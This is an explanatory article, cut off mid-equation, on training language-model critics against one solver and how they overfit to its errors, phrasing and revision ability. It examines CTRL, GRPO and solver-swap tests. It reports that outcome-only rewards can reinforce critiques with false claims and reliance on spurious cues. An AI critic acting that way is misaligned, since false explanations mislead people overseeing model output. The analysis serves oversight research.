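# Critics overfitting to the error patterns of a single training solver

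## Critics, solvers and the meaning of overfitting to one solver

A critic is a language model trained to find faults in the answers of another model, called the solver, and to say how to repair them. Developers use critics to improve a solver's answers without retraining the solver, and researchers study them as a way to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to check. In much of the published work, all the answers used to train a critic come from a single solver. The critic may then learn that solver's typical errors instead of learning to find errors in general.

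Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a critic on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. One sample task was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. According to the critic, Qwen2.5-Coder's program also required even numbers at even positions, which the task did not. The critic suggested testing the odd positions directly and gave the verdict "Incorrect". The same critic can also review programs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that played no part in its training. GPT-4o may rarely make that kind of mistake, may make others that Qwen2.5-Coder does not, and may respond differently to the same advice. The critic still helped GPT-4o on average, but its training did not guarantee this.

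### The critique-revision loop

The solver receives a problem $x$ and writes a first answer $y'$. The critic reads both and writes a critique $c$. A reviser, usually the solver itself, reads all three and writes a new answer $y$. For programs, unit tests then determine whether $y$ is correct.

In Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning (CTRL), a method by Xie and colleagues, each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and an overall judgement of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The critic is prompted not to supply the solution itself. The reviser receives the critique as if it were a user's reply to its first draft. Critique and revision can repeat until the critic labels a program "Correct".

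A critic needs two abilities, which *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls discriminability and helpfulness. Discriminability is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by how often the critic's verdict matches the truth. Helpfulness is how much the critique helps the solver improve its answer. For example, a critic that correctly marks a program as wrong but only advises the solver to "check the edge cases" discriminates well but helps very little.

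Training can also improve one ability and neglect the other. Xi and colleagues trained critics on grade-school mathematics with a fixed solver and based the reward only on the solver's answers before and after revision. When the reward was the correctness of the revised answer, the critic became too conservative, preserving right answers but fixing few wrong ones. When the reward was highest for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

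Later work supports the same conclusion. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of web-page generation, compared critics that differed only in their reward. Critics rewarded only for discrimination or only for helpfulness did worse than critics trained with the full method, which rewards both. Which of the two single-reward critics did better depended on the benchmark. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for accurate judgement with one for successful revision.

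A critic's discrimination depends on which solver wrote the answers it reads, and its helpfulness also depends on which solver revises them. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) isolated the reviser's effect in experiments on writing tasks. They kept the instruction, first response and critique fixed, and replaced a smaller reviser with a larger one. The larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and improved the text more. Replacing a smaller critic with a larger one, with the reviser fixed, raised the rated quality of the critiques but on average did little to improve the revisions. However, a larger model might have improved the text without any critique, and the ratings of critique quality and of how closely the reviser followed it came from another language model. Still, these results make it hard to treat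 helpfulness as a property of the critique alone.

### How CTRL trains a critic

CTRL is a convenient standard case because later studies, including *Critique-RL*, use it as a baseline. Its critic and solver both start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changes only the critic. The training set contains 18,820 competitive-programming problems, each with unit tests.

The first stage produces critiques to imitate. The untrained model is a poor critic of its own programs. On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard programming problems, its critiques raised the share of correct programs only from 7.88% to 8.36%. When Xie and colleagues showed it the results of running the program, its critiques raised the share to 11.76%. They therefore ran one first answer per problem against the tests and turned the result into a hint. If the program passed every test, they suggested brief praise,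 and if it failed every test, they suggested telling the solver to start afresh. For a partial failure, the hint contained the input, the expected output and the actual output. For a crash, it contained the offending code and the error message.

The researchers showed the model the hint and told it to write a critique without mentioning it. They discarded critiques that mentioned the hint anyway. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the critic on the remaining critiques, so it had to produce the same critiques from only the problem and the program.

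This supervised stage made the critic better at telling passing programs from failing ones. Its macro-averaged F1, which weights the two groups equally, rose from 61.19 to 68.55. But the share of programs that were correct after revision with the critic's advice stayed at 8.36%.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes critiques and the tests on the revised program set the reward. Write $\pi$ for the fixed solver, $Q_\theta$ for the critic with its trainable weights $\theta$, and $R(y)$ for a reward of 1 if program $y$ passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Written out in the order of the loop, the critic's objective is to maximise

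$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,y',c)}\big[R(y)\big].
$$

The solver answers a problem drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, the critic comments on the answer, the solver revises it, and the test results are averaged.

The solver $\pi$ appears twice in the objective, and no other solver appears in it. $\pi$ generates $y'$, which determines the mistakes the critic is trained on. It also revises $y'$, which determines which critiques earn a reward, because a critique counts as good exactly when this solver turns it into a passing program. Xie and colleagues drew four first answers per problem in this stage, partly to limit overfitting by showing the critic more varied programs, but all four came from the same solver.

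The solver that revises the answers can be different from the source that wrote them. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of CTRL, trained a small critic to improve GPT-3's revisions, but its training algorithm took the first answers from a dataset. For the alphabetizing task, the researchers made the faulty answers themselves by dropping, repeating or moving words. GPT-3 therefore shaped the critic only through its revisions.

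The reward depends only on whether the revision passes, not on whether the critique is true. In another of CTRL's samples, the task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. Qwen2.5-Coder counted each kind separately and added the totals, so it double-counted any substring that met both conditions. The critique mentioned this overlap but also wrongly claimed that the program looked only at unbroken runs of zeros and ones. It recommended looping over every substring and checking each one, which avoids the double counting even though that claim was false.

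#### Group-relative advantages

Rewards of 0 and 1 need a point of comparison, since a passing revision means little on a problem where almost any critique would have led to one. CTRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each pair $z=(x,y')$ of problem and first answer, the critic writes a group of $G$ critiques $c_1,\dots,c_G$; CTRL uses eight. The solver produces one revision $y_i$ from each critique. The advantage of critique $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

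$$
A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mu_G}{\sigma_G},
$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six others about −0.58. Training makes the successful critiques more probable and the rest less so. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, no critique beats the average and the group teaches the critic nothing. The critic therefore learns only from cases where the wording of the critique makes a difference to this particular solver.

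The full training objective, in the whole-sequence form that also appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_\theta\,\|\,Q_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{Q_\theta(c_i\mid z)}{Q_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(c_i\mid z)}.
$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the updated critic is to write critique $c_i$ than the version that wrote it, and the clipping limits how far any one update can move the critic. The last term penalises the critic for drifting from a reference copy. Xie and colleagues include it to prevent overoptimization, a problem best known from learned reward models whose scores keep rising after true quality has stalled.

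The word "critic" has two meanings here. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, it means a value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect and that the training algorithm uses as a baseline. It outputs numbers, not written feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* uses this meaning when it describes GRPO as doing without a critic model. In CTRL, the critic is the model being trained, and it writes feedback. Xie and colleagues first tried training it with Proximal Policy Optimization, which also trains a value function, but found that the value function's predictions of critique quality were unstable.

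### Wrong answers made right, right answers made wrong

After this second stage, the share of correct programs on CodeContests following one revision rose to 11.76%. A net figure like that hides two opposite movements. The recovery rate $r$ is the probability that the revised answer is right given that the first was wrong. The harm rate $h$ is the probability that the revised answer is wrong given that the first was right. If the solver's first answers are right with frequency $a$, revision changes accuracy by

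$$
\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h .
$$

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) derives this identity for models that revise their own answers without a separate critic, but the same calculation applies with one. The net figure is not enough because it doesn't show how many correct answers were lost. In one of Zhang's cases, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark by revising, but it also changed 19.1% of its originally correct answers to wrong ones.

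Published figures need care because some are shares of all problems and others are conditional rates. Xie and colleagues' wording suggests that their two measures are conditional rates, but they are shares of all problems, since 7.88% correct at first plus 4.73% repaired minus 0.85% spoiled gives the final 11.76%. As conditional rates, CTRL's recovery rate on CodeContests is about 5% and its harm rate about 11%, compared with a harm rate of about 38% for the critic after supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning added about 3.4 percentage points, of which about 2.2 came from spoiling fewer correct programs and the rest from repairing more wrong ones.

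The identity also shows that a critic's benefit can vary between solvers even when both rates stay the same. With a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 5%, a solver that starts at 30% accuracy gains 12.5 points. One that starts at 80% gains nothing, because it has so few wrong answers that correcting some of them adds only 4 points, and it loses 4 points on answers that were right.

Repeated revision makes the balance between the rates matter more. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy on a question approaches $r/(r+h)$ regardless of its starting value. For a simulation, Xie and colleagues described a weak critic with $r=0.15$ and $h=0.3$ and a strong one with $r=0.3$ and $h=0.1$. The formula gives a limit of 33% for the weak critic and 75% for the strong one.

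### What counts as overfitting to a solver

Fix a set of tasks, and let $S_s(Q)$ be the result when solver $s$ works with critic $Q$. The training gain for that solver is

$$
g(s)=S_s(Q_{\text{trained}})-S_s(Q_{\text{before}}),
$$

the difference that training the critic made. A critic has overfitted to its training solver when this gain shrinks or reverses with a held-out solver, one that played no part in the training, while the tasks stay the same. The transfer gap is the held-out solver's gain minus the training solver's gain. If training the critic lifts the training solver from 40% to 48% and a held-out solver from 60% to 62%, the gains are 8 and 2 points and the transfer gap is −6. Comparing final scores alone would miss this, since the held-out solver finishes higher. A negative gap is a symptom, however, and the identity above already supplies one innocent explanation for it: the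 held-out solver had fewer wrong answers to repair.

The idea is older than language-model critics. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) observed that agents trained together in a game can overfit to one another's behaviour. They measured the effect by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same game, and in one game the average reward fell by 34.2%. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports the same kind of failure in agents that had always trained with the same partners.

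Overfitting to a solver differs from memorising problems. A critic that has memorised its training problems fails on new ones even when the answers come from the solver it was trained with. Xie and colleagues removed 47 training problems that overlapped with their benchmarks, which is a sensible precaution against memorisation but does not address overfitting to a solver.

Failure on a new task domain is also distinct from overfitting to one solver. Xi and colleagues trained critics on three mathematics datasets and tested them on two others, where the critics still helped. The solver was the same throughout, so the result is evidence about new tasks but little evidence about new solvers. CTRL's test on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers by GPT-4o, changes both the solver and the task domain. The answers come from a new model, and many of them concern subjects other than programming,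 so a poor score could have come from either change.

A close fit to one solver is reasonable when the critic will only ever serve that solver. Akyürek and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning partly because critiques learned by imitation may not be tailored to the model they are meant to improve. Kim and colleagues deliberately train their critic for one particular reviser, and *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the changing output of the current coding model so that the critic recognises the mistakes that model makes.

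Even a single solver can change during training. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as web shopping and found that the agents' typical failures shifted as they learned. A critic frozen early in training became less useful to the same model it had trained with.

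## How training against one solver narrows what a critic learns

Training against a single solver can narrow a critic in three ways. The critic may get no practice on errors that this solver never makes or never repairs. It may learn to rely on signs of failure, such as a turn of phrase, that don't indicate errors in another solver's answers. It may also learn to give advice that suits this solver's ability to revise. With a new solver, the first two problems mainly harm the critic's discrimination, while the third harms its helpfulness.

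### Errors the critic gets no practice on

Under GRPO, the critic learns nothing from problems where all the revisions pass or all fail. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage because it concentrates training on problems where a better critique can help. But which problems those are depends on the solver.

In three cases, the reward provides no gradient for a particular kind of mistake, such as reading "at most three" as "fewer than three". If the solver never makes the mistake, no training answer contains it, so the critic never has to point it out. If the solver makes it but cannot repair it, all eight revisions fail, and a critique that explains the mistake exactly gets no more reward than one that overlooks it. If the solver repairs it regardless of the critique, all eight revisions pass, and every critique again gets the same reward.

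Rare repairs are almost as uninformative. If each revision passes with probability $q$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ critiques has mixed rewards with probability

$$
1-q^{G}-(1-q)^{G}.
$$

CTRL's groups of eight have mixed rewards about 90% of the time when $q=0.25$, but under 8% of the time when $q=0.01$. Mixed rewards help only if better critiques are more likely to lead to successful revisions. When a reviser succeeds by luck, training reinforces whichever critique it was given.

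How much this matters depends on how much solvers differ in the errors they make. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026) tests ten models on linear algebra and sorts their wrong answers by type, including sign errors, where a single plus or minus is wrong in the middle of a calculation. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies these errors and reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro made none on the benchmark's 660 problems. Four models in the benchmark's third tier, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, made 221 of the 270 sign errors. A critic trained only on Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers to these problems would see no sign errors in training. These counts, though, partly reflect how many mistakes each model makes overall.

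The mix of errors can also vary widely between models. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) classifies the failures of three models on tasks where the answer should be only a number. When Qwen2.5-3B failed, it always gave a wrong number in the right format. OLMoE-7B, which had no instruction tuning, failed almost entirely by adding text around the number. About 57% of Mixtral-8x7B's failures were wrong numbers, 22% were invented steps, and most of the rest were extra text.

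On a much larger scale, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120B labelled the first major error in each answer and grouped the labels into 17 categories, such as computation errors, misread specifications and missing elements. The researchers found distinct error patterns for different model versions, types and families, although this finding depends on how well gpt-oss-120B diagnosed each answer.

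Solvers of different capability also make different kinds of errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that surface-level errors such as self-contradictions become rarer as solvers improve. *Opera* (2026), which pairs a critic with coding agents on long tasks, found that the critic's most common diagnosis concerned the task's requirements when reviewing weaker agents and changes in the program's state when reviewing more capable ones. These results include only errors that the critic flagged, so they would omit any kind of error it cannot detect.

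Other work suggests that the problem has limits. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed wrong mathematical solutions by hand and defined 21 classes of reasoning error. Their results suggest that models of similar size share the frequent classes. *CritICL* (2026) relies on a similar regularity within model families. It identifies the failure modes that persist across a family's weaker members and uses critiques of them to prompt a stronger member. These findings are compatible with those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, since two models can share their most common errors and still make them in different proportions. Gaps in coverage should therefore be smallest between models of the same family or of similar size, and largest when the held-out solver is much stronger or was trained differently.

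### An invented example

The following invented numbers show how different proportions of error types alone can produce a transfer gap. A critic trains against solver A, and solver B is held out. The detection rate is the share of errors of each type that the critic catches.

| Type of error | Share of A's errors | Share of B's errors | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
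| Arithmetic slip | 70% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Misread condition | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Invalid inference | 10% | 50% | 35% | 20% |

If $p_{s,k}$ is the share of solver $s$'s errors that are of type $k$, and $d_k$ is the critic's detection rate for that type, overall detection is

$$
D_s=\sum_k p_{s,k}\,d_k .
$$

For solver A, detection rises from $0.7\times60+0.2\times50+0.1\times35=55.5\%$ to $0.7\times90+0.2\times60+0.1\times20=77\%$. For solver B, it rises only from 44.5% to 46%. The training gains are 21.5 and 1.5 points, so the transfer gap is −20 points, even though the critic is equally good at spotting arithmetic slips by either solver.

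A lack of gradient would by itself explain only part of the gap. It would leave detection of invalid inferences near its starting rate of 35%, and overall detection would end at 78.5% on A and 53.5% on B, a transfer gap of −14. The other 6 points come from the drop in detection of invalid inferences to 20%. This can happen because the same weights handle every type of error, so practice on one type can change how the critic treats another.

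The critic might, for instance, learn to approve any answer whose arithmetic is sound. Suppose each solver gets 60% of its problems right. Only 17% of A's answers without an arithmetic slip are wrong, so approving them is usually safe, but for B the figure is 35%. If a third solver misread conditions as often as B but made invalid inferences in more than about 53% of its errors, training would lower overall detection.

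The example leaves out false alarms on correct answers, which a full account of discrimination would include. Real critics may not get worse at detecting the errors that training neglects. An overall score would not show whether they do. Xie and colleagues give separate scores for passing and failing programs, but those scores do not divide the failures by type.

### Signs of failure that hold for one solver

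A critic can predict that an answer is wrong without identifying the error. If certain features of a solver's answers tend to accompany its failures, training can reward the critic for detecting those features. The same features may be useless or misleading for judging another solver's answers.

Formatting is the simplest case. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, extra text in OLMoE-7B's answers counted as an error, so a critic would be right to flag it. But a critic trained only on that model could do very well by checking the format and ignoring the number. A critic that did this would approve every wrong answer from Qwen2.5-3B, which always used the right format.

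The solver's overall accuracy can mislead a critic in a less visible way. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, and let $e$ be whatever evidence the critic finds in one answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$
\frac{P(\text{right}\mid e)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.
$$

On CodeContests, 7.88% of Qwen2.5-Coder's initial programs are correct, compared with 20.61% of GPT-4o's. Suppose a feature is four times as common in correct programs as in wrong ones. A program with that feature has about a 25% chance of being correct if Qwen2.5-Coder wrote it and about a 51% chance if GPT-4o did. A critic that had learned to assume Qwen2.5-Coder's low accuracy would reject both. On MBPP+, a set of easier programming problems, both models start near 78%, so assuming Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy for both would do little harm.

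Cues of this kind could explain part of CTRL's success. More than half of the improvement from reinforcement learning on CodeContests came from breaking fewer correct programs. A critic could achieve some of that by recognising what Qwen2.5-Coder's correct programs tend to look like, without getting better at finding bugs. CTRL's results don't show that this happened, but the reward would not have penalised it.

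There appears to be no direct evidence that trained critics rely on a solver's phrasing. One could test this directly by rewording the solver's answers without changing their content and checking whether the critic's verdicts change. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, and found that rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores. However, when a policy was trained against such a model, they attributed 43% of the reward it gained to style.

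The closest evidence on learning from one model's answers comes from models trained to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to estimate the probability that another model's answer is right. Like a critic, the predictor learns from questions, a model's responses and whether each response was correct, but it doesn't write feedback. The researchers trained one version on a single model's responses and another on responses from eight models. They also varied how much of each response the predictor could read. The table gives the predictors' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

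| What the predictor reads | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Question only | 70.4% | 72.0% |

The single-model predictor scored 4.7 points lower when given only the answer letter instead of the full response. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But removing everything except the letter also removed the reasoning. Full responses averaged 198 tokens, and some on mathematics exceeded 1,000, so the predictor may have lost arguments it could check as well as wording it could recognise. The 4.7 points are better read as a rough upper limit on the contribution of phrasing.

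The predictor trained on eight models lost less (3.1 points). This may be because some verbal cues are specific to one model, and training on several discourages relying on them. But it was also trained on about eight times as many examples, which may have improved its judgement of the answers themselves.

Given only the question, the single-model predictor was still right 70.4% of the time. It had no answer to judge, so it could only use what it had learned about which questions the model tends to get right. Part of that figure reflects guessing the more common outcome. Xiao and colleagues also removed the answering model's name from the input of the eight-model predictor, and its accuracy with answer letters fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. They used answer letters as a precaution, so that the predictor could not identify the models by their phrasing, but they did not measure whether it would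 have done so.

A model's track record helps predict whether its answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues argue that using it would bias a reward model, because an answer should not earn a high score merely for coming from a model that is usually right. They note that reward models avoid this bias because their input doesn't identify which model wrote an answer. Hiding the solver's identity doesn't prevent the bias in a critic trained on only one solver, because every answer in the training data comes from that solver and the data therefore reflects its track record.

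### Advice fitted to one reviser

A critic can also identify an error correctly and still give advice that the reviser cannot use. Kim and colleagues show in controlled analyses how much the outcome depends on the reviser. They used untrained critics on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, and measured critique quality, adherence, and gain on a ten-point scale. One gpt-oss-120B judge rated the quality of the critique without seeing the revision. Another rated adherence, which is how fully the revision carried out the critique. Gain was the change in the WritingBench score from the first response to the revision.

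In one set of comparisons, the same reviser received advice first from a smaller critic and then from a larger one. Each figure is the result with the larger critic minus the result with the smaller one.

| Reviser | Critics compared | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 8B and 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B and 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
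| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3 8B and 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 8B and 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 8B and 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

In the other set, Kim and colleagues gave an identical critique of the same first response to a smaller and a larger reviser.

| Revisers compared | Author of the critique | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 32B | Qwen3-32B | +1.296 | +0.375 |
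| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Qwen3-32B | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Llama 3B and 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Llama 8B and 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | +1.094 | +0.322 |

A larger critic raised the gain by 0.09 points on average, and a larger reviser raised it by 0.39. Larger critics increased the gain in all five comparisons, including the two in which adherence fell, so better advice still helped. With Llama-3.1-8B, the larger critic raised the gain by nearly half as much as the larger reviser did.

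In every comparison in the second set, the critique came from a model of the same family and size as the larger reviser. Besides being more skilled at rewriting, the larger reviser may have done better partly because it was following advice much like its own.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adherence falls because the critic recommends revisions that the reviser can't fully carry out, which they call a reachability gap. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. The smaller critic recommended local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser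 adopted only isolated parts of it, and adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50.

The pattern was similar for a report on quantum computing, a comparison of earphones and a love poem. For the report, the larger critic asked for named recent studies and details of particular software, but the reviser had no source for these. For the poem, it asked for 12 to 14 lines and a progression through the seasons, but the revised poem had 17 lines and no such progression. Kim and colleagues chose these four cases because the better-rated critique had lower adherence in each. The cases therefore illustrate how the gap can arise but not how common it is, and the researchers warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better.

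The same pattern may appear in programming. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues paired untrained critics and solvers of three sizes and gave the critics the results of running the programs. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, advice from a 14-billion-parameter critic raised the number of solved CodeContests problems by 22%, while advice from a 32-billion-parameter critic lowered it by 11%. With a 32-billion-parameter solver, the largest critic did best and raised the number by 50%. The changes for the smallest solver are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that it solved only about nine problems without advice and that its results with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter critics differed by only three problems.

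A reviser can also follow advice too readily. *Opera* suggests that stronger models act on feedback more readily, which would magnify the effect of both useful and unnecessary corrections. If a critic's training solver ignores much of its feedback, false alarms cause little harm and the reward does little to discourage them, but those false alarms could do real damage when the critic is paired with a solver that follows feedback more closely.

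All of these critics were untrained, so the results show that a critic's helpfulness depends on the reviser, but not that training fits a critic to one reviser. Other evidence indicates that rewarding a critic for successful revisions changes the kind of advice it gives. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares a critic trained on the revisions its critiques produced with one trained on a language model's preferences between critiques. When human evaluators chose their main reason for preferring a critique, those from the revision-trained critic stood out for concrete suggestions that the solver could easily follow. Critiques from the preference-trained critic were often more thorough but vaguer about what to do.

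CTRL's advice changed in a different direction, towards larger rewrites. On CodeContests, Xie and colleagues found that the average similarity between original and revised programs was 0.482 when Qwen2.5-Coder criticised itself without training and 0.313 when it followed the CTRL critic. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL raised the share of correct programs from 30.54% to 33.21%, but the share that timed out also rose, from 10.54% to 16.61%. Large rewrites evidently helped a 32-billion-parameter solver on tests that allowed some slow programs, but a weaker solver might not be able to complete them.

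#### The TAISCORE reward

To fit a critic to its reviser, Kim and colleagues use a reward called the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAISCORE. A gpt-oss-120B judge reads the whole exchange, which in the notation used above is the problem $x$, first answer $y'$, critique $c$ and revision $y$. It first gives four scores from 1 to 10:

- critique quality: whether the critique is faithful to the answer, specific, important and actionable;
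- uptake: whether the revision follows the critique;
- targeted gain: whether the revision improves on the issue that the critique raised;
- prompt faithfulness: whether the critique and revision stay within the original instruction.

The judge then gives a final whole-number score,

$$
T(x,y',c,y)\in\{1,2,\dots,10\},
$$

and only this score serves as the reward. It is not an average of the other four, which the judge writes first as a kind of working. The instructions reserve high scores for critiques that raise important, fixable issues and lead to improvement because the reviser followed them. They call for a low score if the revision improved for unrelated reasons. Training uses GRPO with four critiques for each first response.

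Unlike CTRL's reward, TAISCORE should penalise a critique for a false claim even when the revision succeeds, provided that the judge notices the mistake. But scores are also low for sound advice that this particular solver cannot carry out. Because the reward depends on one judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same exchanges. The two judges agreed on a best critique for 89.5% of prompts, counting ties, and on 77.9% of the pairs in which both had a preference. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one judge, though both judges could share a bias.

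The TAISCORE critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, worked well for Qwen3-8B, the solver it was tailored to. Qwen3-8B's first responses scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. One revision with the critic's feedback added 2.78 points, while feedback from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model not trained as a critic, added 1.49. Revising with no critique added 0.97, and revising with a TAISCORE critique written for a different response added 0.55. Most of the improvement therefore came from feedback specific to the response.

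These comparisons do not show how much of the advantage comes from fit to Qwen3-8B and how much from practice at criticising prose. Separating the two requires training critics for different solvers and testing them with the same one. When Kim and colleagues trained such critics, those tailored to other solvers still helped, but less than the critic tailored to the solver used in the test.

### Whether a close fit is a fault

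Researchers disagree on whether fitting a critic to one solver is a flaw in training or its purpose. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) treats a fixed solver as a bottleneck. It warns that a verifier trained on poor samples from one source may overfit, and that verifiers can learn spurious correlations that raise their reward without making them more accurate. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a critique's usefulness depends entirely on the solver that acts on it, so training should target that solver.

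Two of the main critic-training methods keep the solver fixed and reward the critic for success with that solver, but part of the argument for each method depends on success with others. Xie and colleagues say users can pair the finished critic with any solver. Xi and colleagues give the critic's possible use with stronger solvers as a reason to train a separate critic.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear where the critic will work. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a second critic trained on both solvers gains 15 points of detection on A and 12 on B, compared with 21.5 and 1.5 for the critic trained on A alone. If a fraction $w$ of the errors to be caught comes from A, the specialised critic gains more overall when

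$$
21.5\,w+1.5\,(1-w)>15\,w+12\,(1-w),
$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 62%. A developer who serves only solver A should prefer the specialised critic. One who expects to switch to B next month should not.

Some kinds of fit are safer than others, even if the critic will never be used with another solver. Advice pitched at the solver's level helps for as long as the solver stays the same. A verbal cue may improve the critic's verdicts, but it gives the solver nothing to repair, and it can stop working as soon as an update changes the solver's style. Neglecting rare errors also hurts the critic on the training solver. In the invented example, the fall in detection of invalid inferences lowers its score on A by 1.5 points. Because a fit can go out of date, Kim and colleagues retrain the critic as the solver improves.

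The case for tailoring a critic to one solver is weakest when the critic is meant to help people supervise models. Xie and colleagues regard CTRL's ability to help GPT-4o as evidence that weaker models can help oversee stronger ones. Such a critic must work on answers from solvers more capable than the one it trained with, which may make different kinds of errors. People would also read its critiques. A false explanation may still steer a solver towards a working program, but it would mislead a person deciding whether to trust the program.

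## Testing for overfitting by changing the solver

The most direct test for overfitting is a solver swap, which replaces the solver, keeps the critic and tasks fixed, and measures how much of the benefit of training remains. This takes at least four measurements, because the trained and untrained critics must each be tested with both solvers. Call the training solver $A$, the held-out solver $B$, the untrained critic $U$ and the trained critic $T$.

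| | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training solver | $S_A(U)$ | $S_A(T)$ |
| Held-out solver | $S_B(U)$ | $S_B(T)$ |

Each $S$ is a final result, such as the share of programs that pass their tests after revision. In this notation, the training gains and transfer gap defined earlier are

$$
g(A)=S_A(T)-S_A(U),\qquad g(B)=S_B(T)-S_B(U),\qquad G=g(B)-g(A).
$$

To fill the cells, an experimenter has both solvers answer the same problems, none of which appeared in training, and saves the answers. Both critics review these saved answers, so that neither does better only because it received easier drafts. Each solver then revises its own answers, and the experimenter scores the revisions with tests or an answer key.

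A test of whether the training gain transferred to a held-out solver has to compare the trained critic with the untrained one, because the untrained critic may already help that solver. Suppose solver $B$ scores 60% with no critique, 63% with the untrained critic and 64% with the trained one. The trained critic helps by 4 points, but training added only 1 of them. If training added 8 points for solver $A$, only some of the gain transferred, and the transfer gap is 1 − 8 = −7 points.

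### Changing one thing at a time

A full swap replaces both the solver that writes the first answer and the solver that revises it, so a negative gap does not show which of the causes in the previous section produced it. Narrower experiments can separate these causes.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the first answer | Reviser | Unpractised errors and solver-specific signs of failure, together |
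| Reviser | First answer and critique | Advice fitted to one reviser |
| Wording of wrong answers | The errors themselves | Reliance on a solver's phrasing |
| Type of error, within a labelled bank | The bank, before and after training | Errors the critic got no practice on |

#### Author and reviser

Let $g(a,b)$ be the training gain when solver $a$ writes the first answer and solver $b$ revises it. The transfer gap from a full swap then splits into three parts:

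$$
\begin{aligned}
g(B,B)-g(A,A)={}&\big[g(B,A)-g(A,A)\big]+\big[g(A,B)-g(A,A)\big]\\
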